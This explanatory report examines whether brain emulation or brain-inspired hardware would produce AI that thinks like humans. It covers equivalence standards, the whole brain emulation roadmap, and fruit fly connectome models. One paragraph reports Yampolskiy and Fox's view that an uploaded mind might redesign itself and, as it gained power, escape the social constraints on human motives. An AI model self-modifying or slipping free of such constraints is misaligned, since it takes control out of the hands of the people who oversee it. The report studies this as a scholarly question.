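# Would brain emulation or brain-inspired hardware produce AI that thinks the way humans do?

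## What it would mean for a machine to think the way humans do

Whole brain emulation, neuromorphic hardware and brain-inspired design are three ways of using the human brain as a model for artificial intelligence (AI). An emulation would be a computer model of one entire brain, made by scanning the brain and reproducing its causal processes in software at some chosen level of detail. Neuromorphic hardware consists of chips whose circuits imitate features of neurons, such as the brief electrical spikes they use to signal to one another. Brain-inspired design borrows a learning rule or a layout from the brain without copying any particular brain.

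A machine made in any of these ways might act like a person without thinking like one, because very different inner workings can produce the same behaviour. Cognitive structure means these inner workings, the organisation of representations, operations, memory, learning and motives that produces a mind's behaviour.

The leading AI systems of 2026 take none of the three routes. They are language models, which companies train on text, images and code that people have produced, and run on conventional chips. Their artificial neurons derive from a drastically simplified model of the nerve cell from the 1940s, but they otherwise bear little resemblance to a brain. Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, observe that a transformer, the type of network behind these models, shares neither its algorithm nor its architecture with a brain. Knowing the machinery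 also doesn't settle what kind of thinking it supports. Engineers understand the hardware under a language model very well, but according to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), they fail to predict many of the model's capabilities from its objective, training data and architecture. The question is therefore how much of human cognitive structure AI would have if somebody did build it from a brain's wiring, circuitry or design.

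### What a system does and how it does it

The vision scientist David Marr (1982), in *The Philosophy and the Approach*, used a supermarket cash register to explain three levels of understanding a device. The top level is what the device computes, and why. A cash register adds because addition fits what shoppers expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing, the order of the goods should not matter, splitting them into two piles should not change the total, and a refund should cancel a purchase. These four conditions define addition. The middle level is the representation and the algorithm, such as Arabic numerals and the school method of adding from the right and carrying. The bottom level is the physical implementation. A child with a pencil may follow the same algorithm as the register's transistors, and two engineers once used Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set, to build a machine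 that never loses at tic-tac-toe.

Marr thought the three levels were only loosely coupled. Hardware favours some algorithms over others. A brain has about ten thousand times as many connections as nerve cells, whereas a conventional computer has roughly as many connections as logic gates, so work that a brain can do in parallel often suits a computer better as a sequence of steps. But a programmer can rewrite any parallel procedure as a serial one, and Marr did not think this difference was a reason to believe that computers couldn't do the brain's tasks. Loose coupling means that human thought might not require neurons, and that a machine built from neuron-like parts might still not think the way humans do.

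Marr also compared studying perception through neurons alone to studying bird flight through feathers alone. He was objecting to this as a way to understand perception, but copying a brain may not require understanding it. The makers of an emulation would hope to reproduce the neurons so completely that perception follows, whether or not anyone can explain it.

How close a copy would have to be depends on the standard. Suppose two programs add whole numbers. One works column by column from the right and carries a digit whenever a column passes nine. The other starts at the first number and counts up by ones as many times as the second number. Both give the same correct answer to every sum, so they can't be told apart by their correct answers, but they can be told apart by how long they take. The column program makes three carries in 998 + 7 and none in 512 + 487, so if each carry takes an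 extra step, it is slower on 998 + 7. The counting program is slower on 512 + 487, which takes it 487 steps instead of 7. The programs also make different mistakes. On 998 + 7, a dropped carry can give 995 instead of 1,005, while a missed count gives 1,004.

The two programs are weakly equivalent, in the terms Zenon Pylyshyn, a cognitive scientist, uses in *What is Cognitive Science?*, because they give the same outputs for the same inputs. To be strongly equivalent, they must also produce those outputs by the same internal process. According to the psychologist Michael Dawson in *Using Functional Analysis to Explain Cognition*, this means they must share an input-output mapping, an algorithm, and an architecture, which is the set of basic operations the algorithm is built from.

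Machines with different hardware can have the same architecture in this sense. Pylyshyn's example is the size of the registers in which a calculator stores numbers, which explains why it rounds off long answers. Two calculators with different electronics can have registers of the same size and so make the same rounding errors. Similarly, an emulation on an ordinary computer could share the architecture of a human mind, as long as the software recreated the mind's basic operations and their limits.

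Richardson and colleagues consider Pylyshyn's standard too strict for comparing brains with computers. They rename it "hard equivalence" and set it aside as neither attainable nor desirable for AI. They propose a looser test, under which two systems are more equivalent the more similar their processes of trying, failing and revising are. This test may well be more useful for a language model. Pylyshyn's standard fits a copied brain better, because the people making the copy would be aiming for the strict match it requires. This report therefore uses "strong equivalence" in Pylyshyn's sense.

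### How anyone could tell

Psychologists infer the mind's program from side effects such as timing, errors and intermediate steps, because they cannot read it directly. Pylyshyn's main example is an experiment by Saul Sternberg. People memorised a few letters, then saw a single letter and pressed a button to show whether it belonged to the set. Their response time rose in a straight line with the size of the set, which suggests that they checked the letters one by one, although nobody is aware of doing so. If people stopped at a match, they would make about half as many comparisons, on average, for a letter in the set as for one outside it, so response time would rise about twice as steeply for absent letters. It rose at the same rate for both. Sternberg's data therefore favoured the view that people check the whole set even after finding a match, though Pylyshyn notes that disagreements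 persist.

Timing can also mislead. Stephen Kosslyn asked people to memorise a map and then move their attention across it in imagination. The farther apart two places were, the longer people took to "see" the second one, and many researchers concluded that mental images have something like spatial size. But when Pylyshyn's group asked people to imagine a light going out at one place and coming on at another, the effect of distance disappeared. Pylyshyn argued that people in the original task had been acting out what they knew about scanning a real map, so the pattern came from their knowledge and was not evidence about their architecture.

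An AI system might reproduce a pattern in human behavior because its architecture resembles ours or because it has absorbed many records of what people do. If the match rests on records, it may fail when circumstances change. Centaur is a language model that other researchers tuned on more than ten million human choices in psychology experiments. Richardson and colleagues judge it to be at most weakly equivalent to people, partly because it often still fits people's choices when the task instructions are missing or misleading.

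*Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* raises a more radical doubt. It argues that no timing data or verbal report can decide between rival models of the mind unless each type of state in a model corresponds to a type of brain state. On that view, psychologists can't identify the mind's algorithm without neuroscience. Marr's own work suggests that behavioural evidence can at least help to identify it. He and Tomaso Poggio devised two algorithms for the same task, judging depth from the slightly different images in the two eyes. Mainly because of experiments on human perception, they rejected the 1976 version as a description of the brain and accepted the 1979 one as roughly right. But ruling out one algorithm is easier than proving that the other is correct, so the doubt remains partly justified.

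Linguists are having a related argument about language models. The commentators Resnik, and Nair and Phillips, argue that matching human behaviour on a task does not justify conclusions about the algorithm or its implementation. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), which continues the exchange, expresses more confidence in convergence, the idea that systems that learn to do the same thing will tend to arrive at similar mechanisms. If that is right, a machine might come to share some human cognitive structure without borrowing anything from the brain. Marr's levels allow for this but give no reason to expect it, since one task usually has many possible algorithms.

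### Functionalism and five features to compare

The idea that the same mind could exist in a different material assumes some form of functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role, regardless of what fills the role. Dawson illustrates this with the artificial heart, which does a heart's job without any heart tissue. In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, the philosopher David Chalmers holds that the right kind of computational structure is sufficient for having a mind. Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose denied that computation could ever duplicate certain human abilities, and if they were right, an emulation would fail to reproduce even human behaviour. John Searle objected that a computation might duplicate the abilities and still not amount to a mind. His objection matters less here, because a machine could have the organisation of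 human thought whether or not that organisation suffices for a mind. Functionalism also leaves open the practical question of how finely the causal roles must be described for a copy to count as the same mind.

"Human-like" is a loose term. Dietrich, Fields and colleagues argue in *How Much Like Us Do We Want AIs to Be?* that "human intelligence" is ill-defined and that people often confuse it with broader aspects of human psychology. It helps to compare minds separately on five features: behaviour; representations and operations; limits of memory and attention; learning; and motives and emotions.

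Weak equivalence covers behaviour. Representations matter because the form in which a system holds information makes some operations easy and others hard. Marr's example is numerals. It is easy to see that 1,000 is a power of ten, but hard to spot a power of two without writing it in binary, and multiplication is hard in Roman numerals. Structure also includes limits. Yampolskiy and Fox (2012), in *Artificial General Intelligence and the Human Mental Model*, point out that people typically lose track of nested clauses after about two levels, while a computer handles them easily. As for learning, Shanahan (2018), in *The Space of Possible Minds*, recalls watching an early game-playing program play Space Invaders badly for hours before it became very good. People think of the same game in terms of objects and simple rules, so a person and a program can reach the same score in quite different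 ways. Motives and emotions include the wish to survive, the pursuit of status and a sense of morality, which Yampolskiy and Fox describe as a mix of adaptations to our ancestors' living conditions.

The five occur together in people, but finding one of them in a machine is not enough to infer the rest. Shanahan warns against a similar inference about consciousness, suggesting that we can imagine building an AI that is aware of its surroundings but has no emotions and cannot suffer. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that excellent results on one type of task, such as an IQ test, do not justify assumptions about broad abilities elsewhere, and that a blunder on a seemingly obvious task does not by itself show that a system lacks general intelligence.

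### The space of possible minds

According to a well-known argument, we should not expect an AI to resemble us at all unless something makes it do so. The philosopher Aaron Sloman wrote about the "space of possible minds" in 1984, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky later described it as a map. In the version quoted in *The Universe of Minds* (Yampolskiy, 2014), all humans fit into a tiny circle in one corner, a slightly larger circle holds the rest of biological life, and minds in general take up the rest of the map.

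Yampolskiy and Fox define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, because a definition modelled on people would count only human-like minds as intelligent. They argue that human minds are much alike because sexual reproduction works only while genomes across a species stay similar. The way our minds combine abilities with goals is an accident of evolutionary history, and engineers need not repeat it. On this account, people who expect an AI to have human traits merely because it is intelligent are biased by having met only one example of intelligence. Yampolskiy and Fox cite evolution and markets as powerful optimisers with nothing like a human psychology, though they grant that neither has a person's flexible, general intelligence.

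The number of possible minds is weak evidence about which ones people are likely to build. Yampolskiy proves that there are infinitely many minds by taking one design and adding a delay after each step of computation, first of one nanosecond, then two, and so on. Applying this to an emulated person gives an infinite series of minds that all think exactly as that person does, only more slowly. Which minds people build depends on where they start and what constrains them. Yampolskiy and Fox themselves allow that an AI of roughly human ability may need mental shortcuts like ours, and that the first such systems may be partly modeled on our minds. The argument still supports the rule that anyone who predicts a human trait in a machine should explain what would produce it.

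A copied brain would have a human trait because the original brain had it. Yampolskiy and Fox accept this exception. They write that uploads of particular people and whole brain emulations would, on functionalist principles, inherit the properties of the biological minds they came from, and would start out with human values. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, makes the same distinction between an upload, which was once a human mind, and other minds that run on computers. Yampolskiy groups uploads with all other AI programs, which is accurate in that they all run on computers, but this doesn't change what an upload inherits from the original mind.

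An uploaded mind would be most like a human one when it is first copied. Yampolskiy and Fox expect that running on a computer would make it easier for the mind to communicate and improve itself, and they think it might eventually redesign itself to work better. As it gained power, it could also escape the social constraints that shape human motives. They cite the economist Robin Hanson's 1994 article on uploads but don't discuss his economics, so they attribute the drift away from human thinking to power and self-improvement, not to wages or competition for work.

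They treat the body as another human trait that an AI could lack. People perceive space and time from inside a body, and this shapes even their abstract thought, as when they speak of "wading through" a difficult book. An AI with goals in the world would still need some physical form and some way to perceive and act. It would not need to be centred on a single body, because software can spread its senses and controls over many places and move them. An emulated person would be in an odder position, because their mind would have developed in a body but they might no longer have one.

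A system that is only brain-like has a much weaker claim to be an exception than a full copy of a brain. Researchers have given machines bodies, emotions and social skills, and some have deliberately copied the limitations of human psychology. Yampolskiy and Fox conclude that such isolated features give no reason to expect a wide range of human properties in a complete AI. A full copy would include traits that nobody selected or even understood, while a borrowed part brings only itself and whatever follows from it. A machine with a learning rule taken from the brain might generalise and forget much as people do, yet have no wish to rest, eat or be liked.

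## How copying a brain is meant to copy its mind

At a workshop in Oxford in 2007, specialists in neuroscience, brain scanning and computing discussed what whole brain emulation would require. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) turned the discussion into a roadmap, *Whole Brain Emulation*, which was the fullest early plan for it.

*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* takes the word "emulation" from computing, where it means imitating the low-level functions of one machine on another, and defines it precisely. Suppose a brain has a state x(t) at each moment. One rule gives the next state from the present state and the input, x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and another gives the output from the state, O(t) = h(x(t)). A simulation has to give the same outputs for the same inputs, but its update rule can be anything, so it is only weakly equivalent to the brain. An emulation aims at strong equivalence, so its update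 rule must also match f once we pair each state of the model with exactly one state of the brain. For example, a program that adds by counting can simulate one that adds by carrying, but it can't emulate it, because no pairing of their states makes their update rules match.

### Scanning, translating and running

The first step is to scan a dead brain preserved by chemicals or freezing. Sandberg and Bostrom expected early scans to destroy the brain, since scanning a living one in enough detail looked much harder. A machine would cut the tissue into slices about 50 nanometres thick, and electron microscopes would image each slice at a resolution of about 5 nanometres. The images have to be this fine because the thinnest nerve fibres can be 50 nanometres across or less. Scanning a whole human brain this way would produce about 1.4 × 10²¹ data points.

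A scan of dead tissue misses whatever the brain was doing at the time. Some of working memory may exist only as ongoing activity, so Sandberg and Bostrom think amnesia for the period just before the scan is likely. They don't expect the loss to go much further, because people wake from comas, and some have recovered after near-drowning in cold water temporarily stopped their brain activity. Cutting also damages tissue at the edges of each block, which makes it easier to confuse one long fibre with another. Electron microscopes show the shape of a cell much better than its chemistry.

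In the second step, software translates the images into a database of neurons and synapses, the junctions through which neurons pass signals. It has to align the slices, trace each cell through them, identify the cell's type, and estimate the numbers that describe how each part behaves. Sandberg and Bostrom considered these estimates the hardest and least understood part of interpreting a scan. Shape offers some clues. For example, synapses with a prominent thickening on the receiving side mostly excite the next neuron, while those with a thin one appear to inhibit it. But some synapses are "silent" because they lack a receptor needed to respond, and they look just like active ones in electron micrographs. A model could therefore include a connection in the right place but with the wrong strength.

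The software would also have to estimate what was in any missing or damaged tissue, and it might fill large gaps with generic neurons. That could keep the network working, but it would be less suitable for copying a particular person, whose individual traits may depend on where their wiring differs from the usual pattern.

Next, a computer runs the model, applying rules for how neurons and synapses change from moment to moment to produce a series of brain states. The simulation leaves out any process that the rules don't cover or that happens too fast for the model's time step. For example, some synapses strengthen or weaken depending on which of two neurons fires first, with a precision of under 5 milliseconds, so a coarse time step could change what the emulation learns.

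Even a very good model of a brain would soon diverge from the original. A circuit of just three neurons can be chaotic, so tiny differences in its starting state grow until it behaves differently. Sandberg and Bostrom accept this divergence because brains are noisy anyway. If a model's errors are smaller than the noise, it will do something the original might also have done. But the divergence makes an emulation harder to check, because nobody could compare it with the original spike for spike over a long period.

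Finally, the emulation needs a body and surroundings, either virtual or robotic. The body receives the brain's motor signals and sends back sensory ones. An emulation might manage without them for a short time, but people deprived of sensation or movement seem to develop intellectual and perceptual problems within a few days. A scan of the head alone would also miss what the spinal cord has learned about controlling the body. With a generic cord in its place, the emulated person might need months of rehabilitation, measured in their own time. Including the real cord would add little work because it has about one ten-thousandth as many neurons as the brain.

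### How fine the copy must be, and how good

The roadmap's scale of detail has eleven levels and is adapted from one that John Fiala presented at the workshop. Each level from the fourth to the tenth includes what the previous level describes and adds more.

| Level | Name | What the model represents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computational module | Information and how the mind processes it, as in classic AI |
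| 2 | Brain region connectivity | Functional regions and the links between them that are common to the species |
| 3 | Analog network population | The average activity of neurons or groups of neurons |
| 4 | Spiking neural network | Individual spikes and the changing state of synapses |
| 5 | Electrophysiology | Ion channels, currents and voltages across the cell membrane |
| 6 | Metabolome | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and products of metabolism |
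| 7 | Proteome | Concentrations of proteins and the activity of genes |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | How proteins fit together |
| 9 | Distribution of complexes | Where those complexes sit inside the cell |
| 10 | Single molecules | The positions and random behaviour of molecules |
| 11 | Quantum | Quantum interactions within and between molecules |

Further down the table, modellers need less understanding and more computing power. At level 1 they would have to know how the mind works, so they would really be designing an AI. At level 11 they could rely on basic physics but might never have a computer able to run the model. In an informal poll, the workshop's consensus was that emulation would need level 4, 5 or 6. Two participants were more hopeful about coarser models, and two thought elements from levels 8 and 9 might be necessary, at least at first. The poll recorded the opinions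 of a small group in 2007, and no one had the evidence to settle the matter.

Sandberg and Bostrom also grade how successful the copy is. A parts list, a complete scan and a database that combines them are milestones, but not emulations. A functional brain emulation shows some basic activity typical of a brain, such as the slow waves of deep sleep. A species-generic emulation has the full range of human behaviour and can learn as people do, without copying any particular person. An individual emulation retains most of the memories and skills of one person. The further grades are filling a particular social role, being conscious in the same way as the original, and being the same person, but they mostly leave these aside.

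A species-generic emulation would be enough for AI that thinks the way humans do. An emulation missing someone's childhood memories would be a poor copy of that person, but it could still have human memory, limits and motives. The data would have to come from particular people, though, and blending their data might not work. When researchers fit detailed models to real neurons, they find that quite different ion channel settings can produce the same activity, but each working combination has to be fairly precise. Averaging two working combinations could therefore produce one that doesn't work.

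### The argument from causal organisation

Taken together, the assumptions in the roadmap support an argument with three premises:

1. A person's cognition depends on the causal organisation of their brain, meaning which parts affect which others, and how.
2. There is some level of detail at which this organisation is complete, so that anything finer matters only through its effects at that level.
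3. A computer model that reproduces the organisation at that level also reproduces the cognition.

If all three are true, a successful emulation would match the original person on all five features, from behaviour to motives and emotions, without anyone having to program them.

The first premise is a modest form of functionalism. It concerns how thinking works and leaves open whether a machine could feel anything. So Sandberg and Bostrom say that an emulation could fill a person's social role even if no strong metaphysical assumption is true.

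The third premise is that a computer can calculate whatever the brain does, or at least whatever affects behaviour. Some people doubt this because brains are analogue and computers are digital, and others because they suspect that thought relies on quantum effects, but neither doubt looks like a strong reason to reject the premise. A digital model can represent a quantity as finely as it needs to, and precision beyond the brain's own noise is unlikely to matter. On quantum effects, Sandberg and Bostrom cite estimates that the relevant quantum states would break down about ten orders of magnitude faster than neurons normally operate.

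The second premise is much less certain. It requires a property that Sandberg and Bostrom call "scale separation". A computer has it, because an emulator can work with ones and zeros and ignore the currents that carry them. A laser has it too, because scientists can predict its overall behaviour without following every atom. Turbulent fluid lacks it, so predicting its large-scale motion means simulating the small scale as well. If the brain also lacks it, whole brain emulation isn't feasible by Sandberg and Bostrom's own account.

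Stimulating a single neuron can influence an animal's decision about what it senses, so a model that tracks only the average activity of large groups of neurons would probably miss something important. This is little evidence about whether a model also needs to include proteins. The level of detail needed may also depend on how long the emulation is meant to run. Sandberg and Bostrom think a model that only has to work faithfully for a few days could probably ignore the growth of new neurons. Over months, dendrites, the branches on which neurons receive signals, grow and retract, and lasting changes in synapses involve changes in gene activity. A model at level 4 or 5 might therefore perceive and reason like a person but fail to learn like one.

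The premises don't include an account of how the brain produces thought, and an emulator's builders might not need one. Someone who writes an emulator for an old games console has to know what its processor does with each instruction, but not how the games work. Similarly, the makers of a brain emulation would need a description of the brain's parts and the local rules by which they change. Sandberg and Bostrom give the example of rhythmic firing across groups of neurons, which some researchers think binds the features of an object into one concept. If that is correct, a good enough model would produce both the rhythm and the binding, even if its makers had never heard of the theory.

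Sandberg and Bostrom acknowledge that the makers of an emulation would still need some theory to recognise which data are relevant, and some knowledge of higher-level functions to test the result. Without a theory of what each detail contributes, the makers would have to find out by trial and error which details they could leave out. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore allow that the first emulations might have to be more detailed than later ones.

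### Replacing neurons one at a time

A thought experiment in Chalmers's *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995) illustrates the third premise. Silicon chips replace the neurons in a brain, a few at a time, and each chip responds to its neighbours exactly as the old neuron did. By the end no neurons remain, but the brain has the same functional organisation and the person behaves as before.

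Chalmers uses this to argue about consciousness. If the silicon brain had no experience at all, experience would have to disappear during the replacement. Unless replacing a single neuron could switch it off, it would have to fade gradually. Halfway through, the person's experience of colour would have mostly gone, but they would sincerely report that everything looked as bright as ever. Chalmers finds it very implausible that a rational person could be so wrong about their own experience. He also imagines a switch between a neural circuit and its silicon duplicate. If the two produced different experiences, flipping the switch would make a person's experience "dance" back and forth without their noticing, which he finds equally implausible. He concludes that functional organisation fully determines conscious experience.

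People who reject that conclusion can still accept that the silicon brain would think in the same way. The thought experiment assumes that each chip does its neuron's job perfectly, so reasoning, memory and even characteristic mistakes continue at every stage. Because it assumes this, it isn't evidence that anyone could build such chips. Mogensen points out in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that Chalmers's principle is consistent with a world in which only neurons, glia (the brain's other main type of cell) and similar materials can have the necessary organisation. A chip would also have to do everything important that the neuron did. If the neuron released chemicals that spread to distant cells, or grew new connections as it learned, a chip that copied only its spikes would change how the person thinks. The uncertainty about scale therefore applies even to a single cell.

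### One model neuron, with numbers

Actual brain models use neurons that are far simpler than these imaginary chips. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, modelled 127,400 neurons from the brain of an adult fruit fly. They treated every one as a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which adds up its inputs, gradually loses charge, and fires if its voltage reaches a threshold. Two equations describe it:

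dv/dt = (g − (v − V_rest)) / T

dg/dt = −g / τ

Here v is the neuron's voltage, V_rest is its resting voltage of −52 millivolts, and g is the input still acting on it. The neuron fires at a threshold of −45 millivolts, so its voltage has to rise by 7 millivolts from rest. In the first equation, the voltage moves towards V_rest + g with a time constant T of 20 milliseconds, calculated from the published membrane resistance and capacitance. In the second, g decays with a time constant τ of 5 milliseconds. When an upstream neuron fires, g changes 1.8 milliseconds later by 0.275 millivolts for each synapse between the two neurons, rising if the upstream neuron is excitatory and falling if it is inhibitory.

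Suppose the neuron is at rest when signals arrive through 100 excitatory synapses at once. The input g jumps to 27.5 millivolts. That may look like plenty, but it fades before the voltage can catch up. The solution to the equations, with t in milliseconds, is

v − V_rest = (27.5 / 3) × (e^(−t/20) − e^(−t/5))

The voltage peaks after 9.2 milliseconds, having risen by only 4.3 millivolts to −47.7. The neuron doesn't fire, and its voltage drifts back to rest. With 200 synapses active at once, it reaches the threshold after about 4.3 milliseconds and fires. Its voltage then returns to −52 millivolts and can't change for 2.2 milliseconds. Starting from rest, the neuron needs at least 162 excitatory synapses active at once to fire. If 50 inhibitory synapses are active along with 200 excitatory ones, the net input is equivalent to 150 excitatory synapses, so the neuron doesn't fire.

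Whether a neuron fires also depends on when its inputs arrive. If two volleys of 100 synapses arrive 10 milliseconds apart, the second adds to what is left of the first. Together they would raise the voltage 7.8 millivolts above rest, but the neuron fires before the voltage gets that high. If they arrive 20 milliseconds apart, more of the first has leaked away, and the voltage peaks 6.5 millivolts above rest, too low for the neuron to fire.

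Every neuron in the fly model follows this arithmetic with the same constants, so neurons differ only in their connections and in whether they excite or inhibit. Shiu and colleagues took all the constants from earlier work except the 0.275 millivolts. They chose that value so that stimulating the fly's sugar-sensing neurons at 100 spikes a second would drive a motor neuron involved in feeding at roughly 80 per cent of its maximum rate. *From perception to valence*, a later study of how flies respond to sweet tastes, used the same model and adjusted this value to control how far activity spread through the brain.

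The model sits at about level 4 of the ladder, though it doesn't include everything at that level. Its synapse strengths are fixed, so it can't learn. It also leaves out the shape of each neuron, although a real neuron's branches may do their own computations. It still predicts quite well which neurons take part in feeding and grooming, which suggests that wiring accounts for much of at least some simple behaviour.

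### What counts as an emulation, and how far away a human one is

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the field seventeen years after the roadmap and kept its distinction between simulation and emulation. (Philip Shiu, who led the work on the fly model, is a coauthor.) The report illustrates the distinction with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood event that wasn't in the diary, it would probably make something up. An emulation would find the memory itself or report that it had none. The two differ because a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain.

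The example is slightly oversimplified, since people also invent childhood memories without realising it. A faithful emulation would sometimes do the same, but its false memories would come from the same process as the original person's.

Zanichelli and colleagues' definition requires a model to reproduce the brain's internal dynamics "at a chosen level of biophysical detail", so a model could meet it at the level of spikes and still leave out something that human thought depends on. They therefore treat faithfulness as a separate measure, based on how well the model's predictions match a real brain.

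In the web edition, Zanichelli and colleagues also say that to count as a minimal brain emulation, a model must include approximately all the neurons, follow an accurate map of the synapses, represent different types of cell, use at least point neurons (which have no internal structure, like those in the fly model), and run at the timescale of spikes. The fly model meets most of these conditions, but it has little variety of cell types. Its 127,400 neurons are about 91 per cent of the fly's roughly 140,000, which is enough to count as a "whole brain" under the main report's 90 per cent threshold but not under the web edition's 95 per cent threshold.

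In *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, Schons (2025) gives a stricter list of requirements for what he calls a biologically faithful emulation, which would also need neurons with several compartments, connections that grow and disappear, interacting chemical signals, and a virtual body. He concludes that no existing brain model, for any animal, is fully accurate in this sense. The stricter list is more relevant to human cognition, because a model that met only the minimum might be unable to form a new memory.

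The distance from a fly to a human is enormous, as the 2025 figures from Zanichelli and colleagues and from Schons show.

| | Fruit fly | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | about 140,000 | about 70 million | about 86 billion |
| Brain volume | 0.04 mm³ | 420–460 mm³ | 1–1.5 million mm³ |
| Largest map of synapses | whole brain | 1 mm³, about 0.2% of the brain | 1 mm³, about 0.00007% of the brain |
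| Neurons recorded at once, one by one | about 1% | 1–2% | close to 0% |
| Memory needed to run a model | a laptop's | 1–2 terabytes | 1–3 petabytes |

A mouse has about 500 times as many neurons as a fly, and a human has about 1,200 times as many as a mouse. Larger neurons are also harder to trace. Checking one fly neuron for errors takes a person 20 to 30 minutes, while a complex mouse neuron can take 40 hours or more. Schons puts the full cost of mapping at about $100 per neuron for the smallest brains and over $1,000 for mice. At $1,000 per neuron, a mouse brain would cost $70 billion and a human brain $86 trillion, so mapping a human brain would require a far cheaper process. Costs have already fallen from an estimated $16,500 per neuron for the first map of a worm's nervous system.

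Computing power is less of an obstacle than you might expect from these numbers. A team led by Jianfeng Feng at Fudan University has already run a model with 86 billion simple neurons, as many as a human brain has, on 14,012 graphics processors, though simulating five minutes of brain activity took about ten hours. But the team based the connections on an MRI scan of Feng's brain, and MRI can't show individual synapses. The model therefore doesn't reproduce the brain's wiring, so it doesn't meet the minimum criteria for an emulation.

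Recording neural activity may remain the hardest problem. Researchers can take as long as they like to map dead tissue, but they have to record neurons in a living animal. Zanichelli and colleagues expect physical limits to keep complete recordings of mammalian brains out of reach for the foreseeable future. They propose studying small animals whose wiring and activity can both be measured, learning to predict activity from wiring, and applying the result to larger brains. A human emulation made this way would copy one person's wiring, but researchers would infer much of its neural activity from rules first worked out in worms, flies and fish.

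## How much of a fly's behaviour follows from its wiring

Researchers can infer a brain's activity from its wiring only if the wiring determines most of what the brain does. The fruit fly is the best animal for testing this because several teams have mapped its neurons and synapses, and biologists know what many of its cell types do. Experimenters can also use light to switch on chosen neurons in a living fly and check whether a model predicted the result.

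### Predictions from a map of the brain

The brain model of Shiu and colleagues applies one rule to every neuron, yet 91 per cent of the 164 predictions they tested agreed with experiments on feeding and grooming. This figure slightly overstates the model's success. In one set of tests, they activated 106 types of neuron in flies and watched whether the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube, extended. The model was right about 101 types. But only 14 types made the proboscis extend, so a model that always predicted no movement would have been right about 92. Without these tests, the model's accuracy is 84 per cent.

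Some of the model's correct predictions were hard to guess. Earlier work suggested that a certain class of taste neurons attracts flies to low concentrations of salt. In the model, these neurons suppressed feeding unless the sugar signal was strong, and experiments on flies confirmed both predictions. The wiring clearly mattered, since sugar activated the main feeding motor neuron in every simulation with the real connection strengths but in only 1 of 100 with shuffled ones.

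The model did badly with neurons that inhibit others. Its neurons are all silent until something excites them, so inhibiting an inhibitory neuron changes nothing. In a real fly, many neurons fire spontaneously, so the same inhibition can activate a whole circuit.

A wiring diagram also doesn't record how quickly a neuron responds or how strong a single synapse is. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, used training to fill in these values. They modelled 45,669 neurons of 64 types, connected them as in the fly, and left 734 numbers open, such as the resting voltage of each type. They then trained versions of this network to detect motion in videos and compared the simulated neurons with recordings from 26 studies. The networks' typical prediction of whether a cell prefers light or darkness was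 right for all 32 types whose preference is known. The networks also identified the cells that detect the direction of motion. When the 734 numbers were random, the networks still predicted the preferences for light and darkness correctly, but they predicted direction poorly.

Two networks can share their wiring and training, come close to weak equivalence, and still work differently inside. Lappalainen and colleagues trained 50 networks with the same wiring on the same task, then examined a type of cell that responds to upward motion in real flies. In some networks it responded to upward motion, in others to downward, and in the rest to no particular direction. The average error on the task was 5.297 for the networks with the correct response, 5.316 for those with the reversed one, and 5.357 for the others. The reversed networks did the task almost as well because two types of cell that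 feed into the motion detector had swapped their responses to light and darkness.

### Flies that play video games

Shiu and colleagues' map covered only the brain, so their model had no circuits for moving legs or wings. A newer map, of a male fly, also includes the ventral nerve cord, roughly a fly's equivalent of the spinal cord. The research institute HHMI Janelia released it with computing help from Google, and people then posted videos of virtual flies playing the rhythm game Beat Saber, running Doom, and trading cryptocurrency.

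In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) examined the demonstrations whose source he could find. He concluded that most did not show a full loop from sensation to movement, and that nobody had uploaded a fly. The maker of the Beat Saber fly said it had overtrained on a single track, could not play others, and made little use of what it saw. Other projects trained a flexible controller on top of the connectome or used training to adjust the connectome itself. Mineault thinks the connectome is irrelevant in these projects, though he welcomes the public interest.

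*Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) embeds the connectome in a trained controller for a simulated fly's body, which can be a sensible way to build a controller. But success after training is weak evidence about the wiring unless the same training fails on a scrambled version. In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) mention a case in which a trained decoder made a fly's body walk using a worm's connectome. They avoided this problem by not training any part of their own model.

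### An untrained nervous system

Minnick and colleagues turned BANC, a map of a female fly's brain and nerve cord, into a network of 172,433 cells, 11.75 million connections and 35.7 million synapses. Of those cells, 6,404 aren't neurons (most are glia) and have almost no synapses. They took the neuron equation and all its constants unchanged from Shiu and colleagues. For comparison, they made rewired networks in which every neuron keeps its number of incoming and outgoing connections, and the sign and size of each outgoing one, but has random partners. A response that also appears in the rewired networks doesn't depend on which neurons connect to which.

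The first tests used no body and covered 15 pathways whose role in behaviour biologists already know. The criteria were written down in advance. A pathway passed if it activated or suppressed its target as it does in the animal, and if the effect mostly disappeared in the rewired network.

Seven pathways passed fully. Sugar-sensing neurons activated the motor neuron that extends the proboscis, and bitter-sensing neurons suppressed that response. Two sets of visual neurons that detect approaching objects activated the giant fibre neuron, which triggers the escape jump. A neuron type involved in grooming activated the front legs. Two types of steering neuron sent more drive to the legs on their own side.

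The steering results are less convincing than the others. In the simulated body, stronger drive on one side turns the fly away from that side, but a real fly turns towards it. One of the steering neuron types, DNa02, turns real flies by shortening the strides on its own side, but in a silent network it has no activity to reduce. When Minnick and colleagues gave every neuron a little background input, DNa02 did reduce the drive on its own side, though the effect fell just short of the threshold they had set.

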